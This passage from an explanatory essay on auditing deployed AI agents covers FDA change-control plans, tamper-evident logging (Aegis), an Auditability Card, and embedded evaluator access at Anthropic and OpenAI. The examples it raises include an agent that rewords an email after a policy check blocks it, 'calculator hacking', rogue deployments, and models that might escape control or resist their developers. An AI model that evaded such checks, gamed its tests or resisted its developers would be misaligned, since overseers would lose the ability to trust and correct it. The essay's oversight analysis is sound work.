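The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices that use AI in advance. A maker can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks, and how the maker will develop and test each one. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Mirto and colleagues note that the FDA's guidance on these plans is final, while its guidance on managing such devices over their whole life is still a draft.

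For example, the maker of a program that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promise to release a new version only if it finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of images. The FDA would judge this procedure before the first sale, but the maker would check the evidence about the fifth version, which might arrive years later.

Under both sets of rules, the first approval rests mainly on evidence gathered before release. In the EU, evidence from use then goes into monitoring and incident reports, and the provider may have to correct the system as a result. An FDA plan adds a new test before each planned update, and the maker must still report deaths and serious injuries linked to the device.

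The shop could write a similar plan for changing models. It might run 3,000 simulated cases, cancel the update if any breaks R2, and otherwise use the new version for 5% of customers for a week. Such a plan would work less well here than for X-rays, because a fracture detector has one output to measure, while an agent can fail in ways the plan's author never thought of, as happened with OpenAI's calculator hacking.

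### Records an auditor can rely on

Evidence from use depends on good records. Nian and colleagues describe an agent whose log shows that it looked up a customer and sent an email. The log omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier email, that the agent had changed the text and tried again, and that a person had approved the second attempt. An auditor with this log couldn't tell whether the agent had followed the policy or found a way round it.

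Nian and colleagues cite a static scan of six prominent open-source agent projects as indirect evidence that current agents are far from auditable. The scan produced 617 security findings, of which 269 were rated critical and only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence category. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. These are security weaknesses, not gaps in the logs, but Nian and colleagues reason that a project with unchecked inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That inference is plausible but loose, since a project could leave inputs unchecked and still keep complete logs.

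They have better evidence that keeping good records adds little delay. Their gate, Aegis, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record that contains the hash of the previous record. If somebody later changes a refund in the log from 180 euros to 80, the hash of that record no longer matches the copy in the next one. Over 1,000 calls, checking and recording took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. Because the test included only 48 attacks, the true miss rate could still be about 6%. At the test's false-flag rate, Aegis would wrongly flag about 72 calls a day if the shop's agent made 6,000 harmless ones.

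The signature doesn't protect the log from whoever holds the signing key. The shop could delete a refund, recompute every later hash and sign the new chain. The auditor could detect this if the shop had sent it the latest hash every night.

Sometimes the logs are missing, for instance because someone has copied several agents' work into one report. Nian and colleagues also have a method for this, which slightly biases each agent's choice of words as it writes, so that someone who knows the biases can later estimate which agent wrote what. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly, but it can't establish whether the agents followed a policy.

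Nian and colleagues also propose an *Auditability Card*, on which a developer answers six questions:

- Which actions does the system record?
- Which phases of a run do the records cover?
- Which policies can a program check from them?
- How far can an auditor trace responsibility?
- What protects the records from changes?
- What happens when records are missing?

They concede in their sample card that Aegis only partly traces responsibility when one agent delegates to another, and that it cannot recover missing logs. The card would be more useful with a seventh question about which versions of the model, prompt and tools the answers describe. Nian and colleagues built all the tools behind these results themselves and have not yet used them for a complete audit of a working system.

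### Assessors inside AI companies

The companies that develop the models have a different timing problem, because their staff may use a new model long before customers do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version are too late, because the model could already have done harm inside the company. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors the model. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, gives the example of a hacking incident that involved the company Hugging Face and arose much earlier in a model's development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing doesn't depend on who does the evaluation.

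One solution is to assess the company at regular intervals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to be repeated periodically and did not tie it to product releases. The report considers whether AI agents inside the participating companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Its title gives the period the findings cover.

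Assessments like these require internal records, and the companies decide who gets them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto its publication, though it did neither.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six people can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company can't veto what they publish.

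Anthropic can still redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it, which is a lot to ask because METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

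Even with better access, an audit's findings can also be out of date when they are published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of METR's doubt when the review appeared on 5 November, almost four months later.

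OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. One of the four, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, confirms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review some of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, along with records of earlier test and training runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

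Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, though OpenAI can request redactions. It will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models, which go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will therefore learn nothing from this pilot about internal models, where outside assessment matters most by Apollo's argument.

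### Confidentiality, cost and approval that never becomes final

Anthropic says it withholds some evidence because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of training. Both reasons are legitimate, but an outsider can't tell from a redacted page which one applied. In METR's October assessment, Anthropic said its redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other AI developers.

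The shop's own logs raise the same privacy problem as a monitor's records. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with privacy laws that require companies to collect as little data as possible. The shop could delete old emails and keep only their hashes. If a customer later produced an email, the stored hashes would show whether it was genuine, but nobody could search them for leaks.

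Nian and colleagues answer the objection about cost with their figure of 8.3 milliseconds. This is a fair answer for computing time, but it leaves out the staff needed to review flagged calls, investigate incidents and repeat lapsed tests. Paying for that work would strain a small company far more than a large one, especially if the small company's supplier releases a new model every few months.

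Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to certify yet. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around companies' safety claims, which might push companies to state them more precisely. The approach suits R1, because "no customer receives more than 500 euros in a day" is either true or false. Cotra's objection still applies to claims like "our model would not resist its developers", which are much less suited to this approach. She would rather have the evidence itself made public so that other researchers could judge it, but confidentiality prevents this.

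Approvals that lapse often can also encourage bad decisions. If every update meant weeks of new tests, the shop might keep an old model with known faults, or update without telling the auditor. A rule could let urgent repairs go live at once and require the tests within a fixed time, with a lower refund limit until the tests are finished. The shop could do this safely for R1, because the gate doesn't depend on the model. For R2, it might have to hold emails to new addresses until a person had read them.
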